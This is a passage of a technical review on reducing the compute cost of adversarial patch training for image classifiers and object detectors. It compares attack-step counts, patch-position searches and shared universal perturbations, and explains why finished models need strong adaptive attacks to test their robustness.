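# Reducing the compute cost of generating adversarial patches during training

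## Why training against adversarial patches is expensive, and how the result is tested

An adversarial patch is a small, plainly visible region of an image with pixels optimized to make a vision model fail. The model may be an image classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. Patches also work when printed. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker of a patch on the table, the same classifier labeled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence.

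The best-known defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it from the attacked images. It is slow because each attack is itself an optimization that runs inside the training loop. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the computation, most of which weaken the attack in some way. Judging whether this makes the model less robust requires knowing where the compute goes and how rigorously to test the model afterwards.

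### Pasting a patch instead of adding noise

Most early work on fooling vision models used noise too faint for a person to notice, spread over the whole picture. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, set the two kinds of attack side by side. Faint noise $\delta$ goes on top of the image $x$,

$$x' = x + \delta,$$

with a tight bound on how far any pixel may move. A patch replaces part of the image:

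$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta.$$

Here $m$ is a mask, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term blanks out the patch area and the second fills it, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker can choose any colour for each pixel in the patch, so the limit on a patch attack is its area, rather than its strength as in a noise attack. An attacker needs only a printer to use a patch, but needs access to every pixel of the digital file to add noise.

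The patched area can be quite small. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) used 8×8-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Such a patch covers 6.25% of the image and has 192 adjustable numbers (8 × 8 pixels × 3 colour channels). They kept it out of the central 10×10 pixels so that the attack could not succeed simply by hiding the object. Against an undefended network, ten updates of the patch from each of three random starts raised the robust error, which is the share of test images that the model gets wrong with or without the attack, to 96.9%.

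Rao and colleagues' patches are image-specific: the attack optimizes a separate one for each picture. The toaster sticker is universal, a single patch meant to work on any scene. To make it, Brown and colleagues maximized an average,

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ onto image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants to see. This is a much harder job for the patch. Brown and colleagues point out that theirs had to be far larger than a tailored attack needs; earlier work had fooled a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one well-chosen pixel in each.

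### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over a maximum. They wrote it for faint noise. With the mask in place it becomes

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m,\delta}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta;\, w),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $w$ its weights, $y$ the true label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: for this image and these weights, find the patch and position that do most damage. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that worst patch does little. Rao and colleagues add a second term, the ordinary loss on clean images, and make each batch half patched and half clean.

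Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step then goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images and paste a patch of random pixels onto each.
2. Run the batch through the model to get the loss (a forward pass), then work back through the network to find how the loss changes with each patch pixel (a backward pass).
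3. Move every patch pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the range of valid colours. This completes one attack step.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the patch has had $K$ attack steps.
5. Hold the patches still, make one more forward and backward pass, and this time change the model's weights so that the loss falls.

The next batch gets new patches, since the old ones fitted weights that no longer exist.

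Step 5 treats the patch as a constant, although the worst patch depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, the gradient taken with the patch held fixed is a valid downhill direction for the whole min-max problem if the patch maximizes the loss. They concede that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because a network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. If the inner attack is cut short to save compute, the further it stops from the maximum, the weaker the case that the weight update improves the min-max objective.

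### Counting the passes

Forward and backward passes dominate the bill. Each attack step costs one of each, and so does the weight update, which means that a model update with $K$ attack steps costs

$$(K+1)\times(\text{one forward pass} + \text{one backward pass}).$$

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, state that adversarial training with $K$ attack steps per update takes $K+1$ times the compute of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so their training took eight times the normal compute. Rao and colleagues used 25 steps but attacked only half of each batch, so theirs took 13.5 times the normal compute (12.5 for the attack steps and 1 for the update on the full batch), not counting any search for a good patch position.

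That is the bill for image-specific patches. A universal patch costs more, and the reason lies in the order of the maximum and the average. Metzen and colleagues write the quantity that training should minimize as

$$\rho_{\text{uni}}(w) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\big[L(w, F(x,\xi,r), y)\big],$$

where $F$ pastes the one patch $\xi$ onto image $x$ at a random place $r$. In the image-specific objective the maximum sits inside the average, so each picture poses its own small problem. Here the maximum sits outside, and judging a single candidate patch properly means averaging its effect over the whole dataset. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of that average, and the attack needs many batches to get anywhere. Then the optimum moves. The best universal patch depends on the weights, every update changes the weights, and so in principle the whole search starts again after each one.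 Metzen and colleagues call the direct approach intractable.

The compute needed to rerun a full universal attack for every weight update can be estimated from the paper's settings, though the paper did not run this experiment. Finished classifiers were tested with universal attacks of 2,500 steps on batches of 64 images, so one attack processes 160,000 images forward and backward. The classifiers were trained on batches of 128, so one attack takes as much compute as 1,250 weight updates, and running one for every update would make training take 1,251 times as much compute as normal. Normal training took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. Training with the full attack would therefore take about 13,760 hours, or roughly a year and a half, compared with about two days for the paper's proposed method.

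This much compute is impractical, though the figure assumes the most wasteful policy, a search from scratch every time. One update hardly changes the model, so the last patch is usually a decent starting point for the next. The calculation still shows how much more compute it takes to generate a patch strong enough for testing than is practical for a patch used in training.

Position, rotation and scale enlarge the search further. For a universal patch, the attacker must also average over them, which makes each estimate noisier. For an image-specific patch, the attacker may search for the most damaging position, and each position tried takes a forward pass. Rao and colleagues' fuller search tries a shift in each of four directions after every attack step, which multiplies the number of forward passes by five.

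Training against patches takes even more computation for detectors. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *PBCAT* that the position searches designed for classifiers look for one good spot in a picture with one object, whereas a detector's picture usually holds several objects and each may carry its own patch. The work grows with the number of candidate places, and Li and colleagues judge that extending the older methods directly to detectors would take a prohibitive amount of computation. According to *IPG* (2025), making even one effective detector patch takes considerable time because the loss has to converge.

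A shortcut can cut four quantities:

- the number of attack steps spent on each patch;
- the number of separate patches optimized for each batch, since several images can share one;
- the number of positions tried;
- how often the patches are renewed.

Running the attack less often can save the most compute in theory. If a $K$-step attack on the full training batch runs only once every $R$ updates, the average number of forward-backward passes per update drops from $K+1$ to $1+K/R$. With $R$ equal to $K$, adversarial training takes only twice as much compute as normal training. But the model then spends most of its time learning from patches made for older weights. The other ways to save compute also have drawbacks. A patch optimized for only a few steps may be weak, one shared patch offers little variety, and a randomly placed patch may miss the spots where the model is vulnerable.

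### Testing the finished model

These losses may not show up in the training curves, which measure only how the model performs against the patches used in training. Finding them takes a separate attack on the finished model, and even that may miss them.

The standard test of a defence is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. The threat model is the agreed set of limits on what the attacker may do, which for patches are mostly limits on size and placement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea into a long checklist and stresses that running existing attacks with default settings reveals very little. Even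 adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose creators had already tried their own adaptive attacks.

Patch defences have done little better since. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven of them and found that adaptive attacks got past many, though a few held up relatively well. One of these needs about half a minute per image. Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on a person detector protected by each of ten defences that filter images or look for patches. With an ordinary patch, average precision (AP, the usual accuracy score for detectors) ranged from 19.3 to 64.4. The undefended detector scored 37.3, so some defences made detection worse. Against patterned clothing optimized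 to hide the wearer, none scored above 6.0. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained detector scored 77.6 and 60.2 in the same two tests, which helps explain why people use adversarial training despite the compute it needs.

An adversarially trained model has no filter or patch detector to get around. The attacker has its exact gradients, so an adaptive attack on it is mostly a matter of effort: more steps than in training, more restarts (repeats from a new starting patch, keeping the most damaging result), and better-tuned settings. Rao and colleagues measured how much the effort matters. Their attack on CIFAR-10 placed patches at random, and they ran it against four networks: an undefended one, one trained on patches of random colours, and two trained with 25-step attacks, the first with the patch always in the same place and the second with it in random places. The robust errors, in percent,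 were:

| Attack | Undefended | Random colours | Trained, fixed place | Trained, random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 3 restarts | 96.9 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 16.4 |
| 25 steps, 3 restarts | 98.9 | 76.1 | 33.7 | 16.7 |
| 50 steps, 3 restarts | 99.7 | 86.6 | 35.3 | 16.8 |
| 100 steps, 3 restarts | 99.8 | 93.8 | 43.3 | 18.1 |
| 500 steps, 3 restarts | 99.9 | 95.1 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| 1,000 steps, 3 restarts | 100.0 | 97.5 | 73.9 | 57.2 |
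| 100 steps, 30 restarts | 100.0 | 99.4 | 71.2 | 33.0 |

The last column matters most. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check that an attack has converged. On this network, going from 25 steps to 50 moves the error by only a tenth of a point, so a tester might well stop there, with a robust error of about 17%. At 1,000 steps the error is 57.2% and still climbing steeply. It reached 60.9% when Rao and colleagues scored each image by the worst result over 33 restarts, some of 100 steps and some of 1,000. (Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring by the best attack on each image, because different attacks succeed on different images.) The network is therefore more robust than an undefended one, but much less robust than a test with few steps suggests.

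A model can resist the attack it trained on and still fail against a stronger one. Training lowers the loss only at the patches that the inner attack finds. If that attack is weak, it finds a narrow and predictable set, and the model can learn to handle just those. Mądry and colleagues saw this with faint noise, where networks trained on a large one-step attack overfitted to its examples and had no robustness against PGD. Training may also produce gradient masking, in which the local gradient of the loss is not a useful guide to damaging inputs. Those inputs still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient from the usual starting point does not reach them. For both reasons, Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training.

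A classifier's measured accuracy under patch attack depends heavily on where the search for the patch starts. Metzen and colleagues tested a Tiny ImageNet classifier (64×64 images, 200 classes) that had been trained against a single, slowly changing patch with a random start. Its accuracy was 49% on clean images and 41% under universal patches that also started from random pixels. When they attacked the same model with patches of the same size that started from pieces of real photographs, accuracy fell to 9%.

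A gradient-free attack can check for this kind of false robustness. It tries changes to the patch and observes the model's output without using gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. Because it has less information than a gradient attack, it should be weaker, and Carlini and colleagues treat the opposite result as strong evidence of masking. Metzen and colleagues ran a random search called Patch-RS against the classifier that had kept 41% accuracy under gradient attacks from random starts, and its accuracy fell to 26.7%. That result alone should have made a tester suspicious. However, the attack that started from photographs lowered accuracy further than Patch-RS did, so the gradients were still usable from a better starting point.

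Stronger testing also bears on whether training against image-specific patches protects a model from universal ones. In theory it should. For any fixed model and the same set of allowed patches,

$$\max_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\xi} L\big],$$

since an attacker who must use one patch everywhere cannot do more damage than one who tailors a patch to each image. Rao and colleagues' results agree with this. On CIFAR-10, universal patches aimed at one class produced a robust error of 74.8% on the undefended network and 9.1% on their most robust one, whose error on clean images was already 8.8%. Metzen and colleagues found nearly the reverse on Tiny ImageNet, where a classifier trained on image-specific patches scored 57% on clean images and 6% under the strongest universal patch. The experiments differ in several ways. Metzen and colleagues' patches covered about 14% of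 the image, their training attack had five steps where Rao and colleagues' had 25, and they tuned the test attack over seven step sizes and three momentum settings for every model. Only a few of those combinations badly hurt this classifier when the patch started from random pixels, so a less patient tester could easily have passed it as robust. The inequality itself is safe, but it compares true maxima, and five steps from random noise probably come nowhere near them.

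## Fewer attack steps and a cheaper search for the patch position

The most direct way to reduce the compute needed for patch training is to shorten the inner attack, either by updating the patch fewer times or by trying fewer positions. Pixel updates and position tests share one compute budget, since a forward pass that tests a new position cannot also improve the pixels. Rao and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of 32×32 photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

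### Moving the patch while optimizing it

The attack updates the pixels of an 8×8 patch with PGD, keeping the patch out of the centre of the image. After each update, it tries shifting the patch by two pixels and keeps the shift if the loss goes up. Testing a shift takes one forward pass and no backward pass. The faster version tests one random direction per step, while the full version tests up, down, left and right and takes the best, which adds four forward passes. At the end, the attack returns the patch from the step with the highest loss.

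An 8×8 patch fits in 336 places around the forbidden centre of a CIFAR-10 image, so testing every position after every step would take too much compute. The two-pixel search takes far less because it tests only nearby positions. If the best direction leads into the centre, the patch stays where it is for that step, even if another direction would also have raised the loss. The search also compares the shifted patch's loss with the loss from before the latest pixel update. This saves a forward pass, but a shift can then seem to help when only the pixel update raised the loss.

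Rao and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-20) from scratch for each placement rule, always with 25 attack steps and a single start. The training did almost no harm to accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the patch-trained networks had errors of 8.7% to 10.1%, against 9.7% for the undefended network, and on GTSRB none exceeded the undefended network's 2.7%. The main drawback of this defence is therefore the compute it needs, at least on small images with the centre left free.

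### How a short test hides the difference

Besides overstating a model's robustness, a short test can hide which training method is better, which matters more to anyone choosing between cheap and expensive inner attacks. The table gives robust errors on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the test attack uses the four-direction search:

| Placement during training | 50 steps, 3 restarts | Worst of 33 longer restarts |
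|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 48.4 | 85.1 |
| Random | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| Random, then one-direction search | 26.0 | 62.8 |
| Random, then four-direction search | 24.4 | 45.1 |

In the short test, the last three networks score within 1.6 points of each other. With 1,000 test images, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a developer would reasonably conclude that the position search didn't help and drop it. The longer test uses 30 restarts of 100 steps and three of 1,000, or 6,000 patch updates per image, compared with 25 in training. In that test, the network trained with the four-direction search is 18 points ahead, while the one-direction search still shows no benefit on this dataset.

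Restarts also partly search for the patch position, because each one begins at a new position. Against the network trained with random placement, adding the four-direction search to the short test raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7%. Adding it to the long test raised the error only from 60.9% to 63.3%, probably because 33 random starts already sample a sizable fraction of the 336 positions.

### Fifty forward passes

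Part of the position searches' advantage came from using more compute. Rao and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving every training attack 50 forward passes per image, which allowed 50 steps with random placement, 25 with the one-direction search, or 10 with the four-direction search. On CIFAR-10, random placement had the lowest robust error under the strongest placement attack, at 35.7%, compared with 62.8% for the one-direction search and 56.5% for the four-direction search. On GTSRB, the one-direction search had the lowest, at 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random placement and 23.2% for the four-direction search. Rao and colleagues cautiously concluded that random placement may be better when compute is limited.

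The budget leaves out the backward passes, however, and those were 50, 25 and 10. *AttackBench*, a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, uses a fairer rule: *AttackBench* (2024) counts both forward and backward operations towards an attack's limit. For deep convolutional networks with large batches, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the cost of a backward pass close to twice that of a forward pass. At that ratio, with one forward pass as the unit, an attack of $K$ steps costs

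- $3K$ with random placement,
- $4K$ with the one-direction search,
- $7K$ with the four-direction search.

The three supposedly equal attacks therefore use 150, 100 and 70 units of compute, so random placement had more than twice the compute of the four-direction search. Training takes 26, 17.7 and 12.7 times the normal compute, a slightly smaller relative difference because only half of each batch is under attack.

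The networks from the main experiment, trained with 25 steps each, allow a better comparison. Every network below faced the same long test with the four-direction search, and the last two columns give robust error in percent:

| Training attack | Steps | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in units | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-direction search | 10 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
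| Random placement | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| One-direction search | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Random placement | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Four-direction search | 25 | 125 | 25 | 175 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

At about 70 units, the CIFAR-10 result reverses. Ten steps with the four-direction search beat 25 steps with random placement by almost seven points and use slightly less compute. With about twice as much compute, random placement is better. It reaches 35.7% with 50 steps, compared with 45.1% for the four-direction search, which uses more compute. The published conclusion therefore holds for CIFAR-10 at the higher compute level but not at the lower one, where someone short of compute would be working.

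On GTSRB, doubling the attack steps worsened the error of random placement from 16.4% to 20.0%. Keeping 25 steps and adding the one-direction search takes a third more compute and reduced the error to 10.4%. Position seems to matter more on road signs than on CIFAR-10 because much of the picture is background. On the undefended GTSRB network, a patch fixed near the top left corner produced a robust error of only 12.5%, while randomly placed patches produced 95.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same corner patch produced 99.9%. Random placement during training on signs therefore probably puts many patches where no pattern would do much harm.

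These comparisons rest on one trained network per row, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, including the apparent harm from extra steps on GTSRB. The 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute is also an assumption. Epoch AI gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, and careful code can lower the ratio because an attack step needs gradients only for the patch, not the weights. At 1:1, the three attacks with 50 forward passes would use 100, 75 and 60 units of compute, a narrower gap than at 2:1.

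### Choosing the position before the content

Rao and colleagues move the patch while its pixels change. In a slightly older defence, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik choose the position at the start and keep it fixed. They wanted a single training attack that would protect against adversarial eyeglass frames, stickers on stop signs and printed patches. They chose a rectangle that can be placed anywhere in the image, including over the object, and called training against it "defense against occlusion attacks".

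The obvious way to find the worst rectangle is to run PGD at every position and keep the most damaging result. Wu and colleagues judged this too slow and split the job in two:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, run the model at each position, and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Hold that position and run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.

They skip positions to save time, moving the rectangle five pixels at a time on 224×224 face photographs and two at a time on 32×32 traffic signs. Even so, the grey search takes one forward pass per position. Their faster version therefore begins with one forward and one backward pass on the clean image and scores every position by

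$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rectangle}} (\nabla L_i)^2,$$

where $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$. A high score means that the model is sensitive to small changes there. The grey rectangle then visits only the $C$ best-scoring positions, with $C=30$ for faces and $C=10$ for signs.

With $P$ positions and $K$ attack steps, and a backward pass again costing two forward passes, the full approach costs $3KP$ units per image. The grey search brings this down to $P+3K$, and the gradient-guided search to $3+C+3K$. About 961 positions are available for a 70×70 rectangle on a face, and 169 for a 7×7 rectangle on a sign, which gives these costs:

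| Method | Faces, 50 steps | Signs, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at every position | 144,150 | 15,210 |
| Grey search, then PGD | 1,111 | 259 |
| Gradient-guided search, then PGD | 183 | 103 |
| PGD at a random position | 150 | 90 |

Choosing the patch's position separately from its content removes more than 98% of the computation, and the gradient step makes a position search take only slightly more compute than no search.

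Measured times match only part of this count. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, timed 50-step attacks on 470 test faces. PGD without a search took 108 seconds, the gradient-guided version 129 and the exhaustive version 249. The gradient-guided search added 19% to the time, close to the 22% that the count predicts. The exhaustive version took 2.3 times as long as PGD without a search, where the count predicts 7.4. Li and Ji do not explain the times, but the position trials are independent and need no stored gradients, so a graphics processor can run many at once, whereas each PGD step depends on the one before it. Counting passes probably overstates the time a position search adds in practice.

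### What the grey rectangle can miss

The loss under a grey rectangle measures how badly the model performs when those pixels are hidden. Li and Ji object to Wu and colleagues' method because an optimized patch also adds new content, so the best position for hiding pixels may not be the best position for the patch. The gradient score has a further weakness because it measures the model's response to tiny changes in the original pixels, whereas a patch replaces them completely.

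Li and Ji's own attack uses a trained network to choose position and pattern together. On an undefended face classifier, with patches covering 2% of the image, it succeeded on 76.4% of images, compared with 64.5% for the exhaustive grey search followed by PGD and 62.3% for the gradient-guided version. When Li and Ji gave their attack random positions, its success fell to 58.8%, so its lead came from where it put the patches. With patches covering 10% of the image, about the size Wu and colleagues used for faces, all three methods scored above 99%, so the comparison doesn't separate them. These results support the objection well for small patches but don't test it for large ones.

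*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports the same pattern for attackers who see only a model's outputs. Optimizing the patch's pixels and position together beat a two-step attack. It also beat Rao and colleagues' method of alternating between the two, although that method had to use estimated gradients in this setting. *IAP* (2025), an attack that aims for inconspicuous patches, still uses two steps, fixing the position before optimizing the pixels.

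A weaker attack matters for training only if it leaves the finished model less robust. Li and Ji retrained Wu and colleagues' defence with both searches and attacked the results:

| Test | Gradient-guided search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames on faces, 300 steps | 81.9 | 85.9 |
| Stickers on stop signs, 1,000 steps | 82.8 | 90.8 |
| Patch covering 5% of an ImageNet photo | 47.3 | 50.6 |

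The figures are accuracies in percent. The lower-compute search reduced accuracy by three to eight points. An undefended model scored 0.0, 24.3 and 0.1 in the same tests, so most of the protection remained.

Wu and colleagues' own results are less consistent. On faces, they tested the trained networks against universal patches covering 20% of the image. With a 100×50 training rectangle, networks trained using the exhaustive search had 81.2% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the gradient-guided search. With a 70×70 rectangle, the exhaustive search gave 63.2% and the gradient-guided search 92.2%. On traffic signs, with 7×7 rectangles, the gradient-guided search usually gave higher accuracy against universal patches. These large differences in both directions suggest that individual training runs differ by as much as the effect of the search method.

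### How many steps inside the rectangle

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps used in training. They paired 7, 20, 30 and 50 steps with step sizes of 32, 16, 8 and 4 respectively, on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Every combination can change a pixel by at least 200 levels, enough to turn mid-grey into black or white. The table gives percentage accuracy on stop signs after a 1,000-step sticker attack. An undefended network scored 25%.

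| Rectangle and search | 7 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, exhaustive | 85 | 79 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| 7×7, gradient-guided | 79.5 | 83 | 84 | 81.5 |
| 10×5, exhaustive | 71 | 85 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 10×5, gradient-guided | 78 | 80.5 | 81 | 81.5 |
| Average | 78.4 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 81.3 |

Training with seven attack steps gave the lowest average accuracy, but only by three to six percentage points, and there is no clear trend beyond 20 steps. The test set contains only 40 stop signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 points. For the 7×7 rectangle, the training attack that uses the least compute, gradient-guided search with seven steps, takes 34 units per image. The one that uses the most, exhaustive search with 50 steps, takes 319. This ninefold reduction in compute lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 79.5%. Cutting the attack to one step is riskier because training can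 collapse.

These networks barely weakened as the test attack grew longer. The best one, trained with the exhaustive search and 30 steps, scored 92% against 10 and 100 attack steps and 90.5% against 1,000. The same setup with the gradient-guided search fell from 85% to 84%. Rao and colleagues' network with random placement looked just as stable up to 100 steps but lost 39 points by 1,000.

The two tests differ too much for this to show that Wu and colleagues' defence is stronger. Their stickers and eyeglass frames are placed at positions fixed in advance, and their universal patches at random ones. None of these attacks searches for the position where a particular image is weakest, whereas the training attack and Rao and colleagues' test both do. The sign classifier's accuracy on the full set of clean signs also fell, from 98.7% to 92.5% with the exhaustive search and to 95.8% with the gradient-guided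 one. Rao and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps because they kept the patch off the centre of the image.

### Better positions for less compute

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured how much a patch's position matters by pasting ready-made patches onto ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart. One 50×50-pixel patch, covering about 5% of the picture, fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but on 84% of images at least one position worked. Some of that gap arises because the patch can cover the object, and because trying thousands of positions produces some successes by chance. The gap is still large enough to suggest that random placement during training often exposes the model to a much weaker attack than the same patch could deliver.

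Kimhi and colleagues also tested choosing the position without the classifier. They used a ready-made segmentation network, which labels each pixel as object or background, to find where the patch covers the most object. This raised the success rate from 39% to 46%, and from 36% to 39% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Because these positions do not depend on the classifier's weights, a trainer could compute them once for the whole dataset. But the gain is modest, and nobody has shown that it carries over to training. Always attacking an image in the same place can also leave the network vulnerable at other positions. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on a fixed position, and its robust error was 63.4% there and 85.1% when the attacker could choose the position.

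Another option is to choose the moves better. Position is a discrete variable, so the gradient used to update the pixels does not directly show where to move the patch. The search in *Sparse-RS* (2020) jumps to a random position within a square around the current one and shrinks the square as the attack goes on, exploring widely at first and making fine adjustments later. Each iteration tries either a new position or new pixels and takes one forward pass. With 10,000 such trials and 20×20 patches, the method fooled a ResNet on 79.5% of ImageNet images without gradients, close to the 82.2% that Rao and colleagues' attack reached with them. The gap was wider on a VGG, at 87.8% against 98.3%. Ten thousand trials are far too many for a training loop, but the shrinking jumps could replace Rao and colleagues' two-pixel moves with the same compute per trial.

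Training can also use a learned model of which patch positions are most damaging. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) tested a grid of positions on 100 face photographs and found that the damaging ones cluster in a few regions, which overlap considerably across four face classifiers. They consider the overhead of earlier training with position search unacceptable. Instead, they train a small network that predicts a probability distribution over positions and rotations for each face, using five bell curves so that it can cover several weak regions. Each training round updates this network, draws positions from its output, and then updates the classifier on both patched and clean faces. Wei and colleagues report a significant gain in robustness against attacks that search for a position. However, their patches carry a fixed picture,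 such as a cartoon sticker, so the inner attack does not optimize pixels, and the result does not show how robust the classifier would be to patches with optimized pixels.

Another reason to keep placement random applies to object detectors, which can learn to infer an object's bounding box from the patch if the patch always sits at the same spot relative to the box. Li and colleagues therefore draw each patch's position at random from a bell curve centred on the box, and use gradients only to select which parts of the patch to optimize.

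## One patch shared by many images

The attacks in the previous section optimize a separate patch for every image and discard it after one weight update. A patch shared by many images isn't tied to any one of them, so training can keep it and continue improving it in the next batch. Sharing also makes the training attack more like a printed sticker, which has to work in whatever scene the camera captures.

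Two versions of this idea appeared within weeks of each other in late 2018. Universal adversarial training keeps one perturbation for the whole dataset, while shared adversarial training computes a new one for each group of images in a batch. A perturbation is any change an attacker makes to an image, whether added noise or a pasted patch. Both methods were designed for faint noise spread over the whole image. When Metzen and colleagues later tried them on patches, neither gave much protection.

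### One perturbation for the whole dataset

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, use a single perturbation $\delta$ that lasts for all of training. Each batch gives $\delta$ one gradient step, and the steps accumulate over the 80,000 batches of a CIFAR-10 run. Write $L_B$ for the average loss on batch $B$, $\tau$ for the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ for the noise limit. Leaving out momentum, one round of the alternating version is

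$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \tau\,\nabla_w L_B(w_t,\delta_t),$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L_B(w_{t+1},\delta_t)\big].$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every pixel change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so one step moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, which is enough to take it from no change to the limit. The weights change between the two lines, so the second gradient needs its own forward and backward pass. Each batch therefore takes two forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each for normal training and eight of each for adversarial training with seven attack steps.

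The simultaneous version computes both gradients at the old weights:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\delta_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L_B(w_t,\delta_t)\big].$$

The only difference is that $w_t$ replaces $w_{t+1}$, so one backward pass is enough. That pass already works back from the output to the first layer to compute the weight gradients. Continuing it to the input gives the gradient for the pixels, and averaging this over the batch gives the gradient for $\delta$. Shafahi and colleagues expected the change to do little harm, reasoning that a universal perturbation hardly depends on which images are in the batch.

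They allowed noise of up to 8 colour levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, then attacked the finished networks with newly optimized universal noise of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent, for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an AlexNet on ImageNet:

| Training | Compute | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
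| Normal | 1× | 95.2 | 9.2 | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| Image-specific, 7 steps | 8× | 87.3 | 86.1 | – | – |
| Single perturbation, alternating | 2× | 93.5 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| Single perturbation, simultaneous | about 1× | 93.5 | 86.1 | 48.4 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the alternating version was more accurate than image-specific training on both clean and attacked images, and it used a quarter of the compute. The ImageNet column has no image-specific row because, according to Shafahi and colleagues, no ImageNet model could resist image-specific noise that large. They also trained a much deeper network, a ResNet-101, which had 74.4% accuracy under universal noise, compared with 7.2% for a normally trained one.

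The simultaneous version lost more accuracy under attack than one would expect from the argument for it. Halving the compute lowered that accuracy by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet. The method is still worthwhile for someone who otherwise lacks the compute for adversarial training, since it raised the ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 28.3% with almost no extra computation.

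This robustness doesn't extend far beyond universal noise. Under a 20-step image-specific attack on CIFAR-10, the alternating version's accuracy was 17.2%, compared with 45.8% for the network trained on image-specific noise. This gap matters a lot if the attacker can edit each image file, but little if the threat is a sticker made in advance.

### One perturbation for each group of images

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018), the authors doubted that a single perturbation, updated a little at a time, could keep up with the changing weights. Their method starts afresh in every batch:

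1. Split the batch of $d$ images into $d/s$ groups of $s$ images.
2. Give each group one random perturbation.
3. Take $K$ PGD steps, each following the gradient of the average loss over the group.
4. Apply each group's perturbation to all its images and update the weights.

With $s=1$ this is ordinary image-specific training, and with $s=d$ the whole batch shares one perturbation. Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the average loss when the attacker finds the best perturbation for each group of $s$ images. If each larger group is made up of two smaller ones, then

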